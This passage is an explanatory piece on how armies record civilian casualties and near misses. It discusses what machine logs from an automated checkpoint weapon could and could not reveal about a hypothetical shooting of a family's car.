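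In 2008 the NATO-led force in Afghanistan set up a cell to track civilian casualties, the first such large-scale effort by a warring party. In 2011 it replaced the cell with a team that also analysed the records and recommended changes. The force credited this team with much of its later success in reducing civilian casualties. The Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, wanted armies to have such a system before a war starts.

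A US Army manual of 2012 recommended a standard database that would cover near misses as well as casualties. Near misses are valuable because they are more common and the people involved survive to describe them. Investigations could also change practice quickly. One sergeant recalled that in Iraq in 2005 his unit was allowed to shoot people for using mobile phones, until an inquiry showed that the policy was killing civilians.

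### What machine logs add

A log remains available after a unit goes home, and it can record every near miss, even those nobody judged important. At the barrier, these would include each time the machine recommended force and a guard refused. If this happens every Friday evening, the army can look for a cause, such as a market that closes at dusk, before somebody gets shot.

Stumborg and colleagues list what such a log might need, including the software version behind each action, the operator's commands and any loss of signal. They also ask whether outsiders can inspect it and whether the army keeps it until the time limit for prosecuting any crime has passed. They accept that logs may be impractical for disposable machines. Those are the machines a commander is most likely to put far out on the road, so he should have them send their data back as they record it.

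In the family's case, the log proves that the car was braking, which the army might otherwise have disputed for years. But the entry "no response to warning" was misleading, because the driver did respond to the siren, which he mistook for an ambulance's. No log can show what he thought the siren meant, and if the gun had fired a second earlier, the log couldn't have shown that he was about to stop. It also can't establish whether the operator's belief was reasonable or how much risk the guards should have accepted.

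The investigators will probably recommend both a new locking rule and a longer approach road. The locking rule is new software, so the army has to restart its count of clean trials. Moving the line to 141 m and adding blocks needs much less proof, because it gives every driver more time whatever the software does. The army can make those changes the same week.
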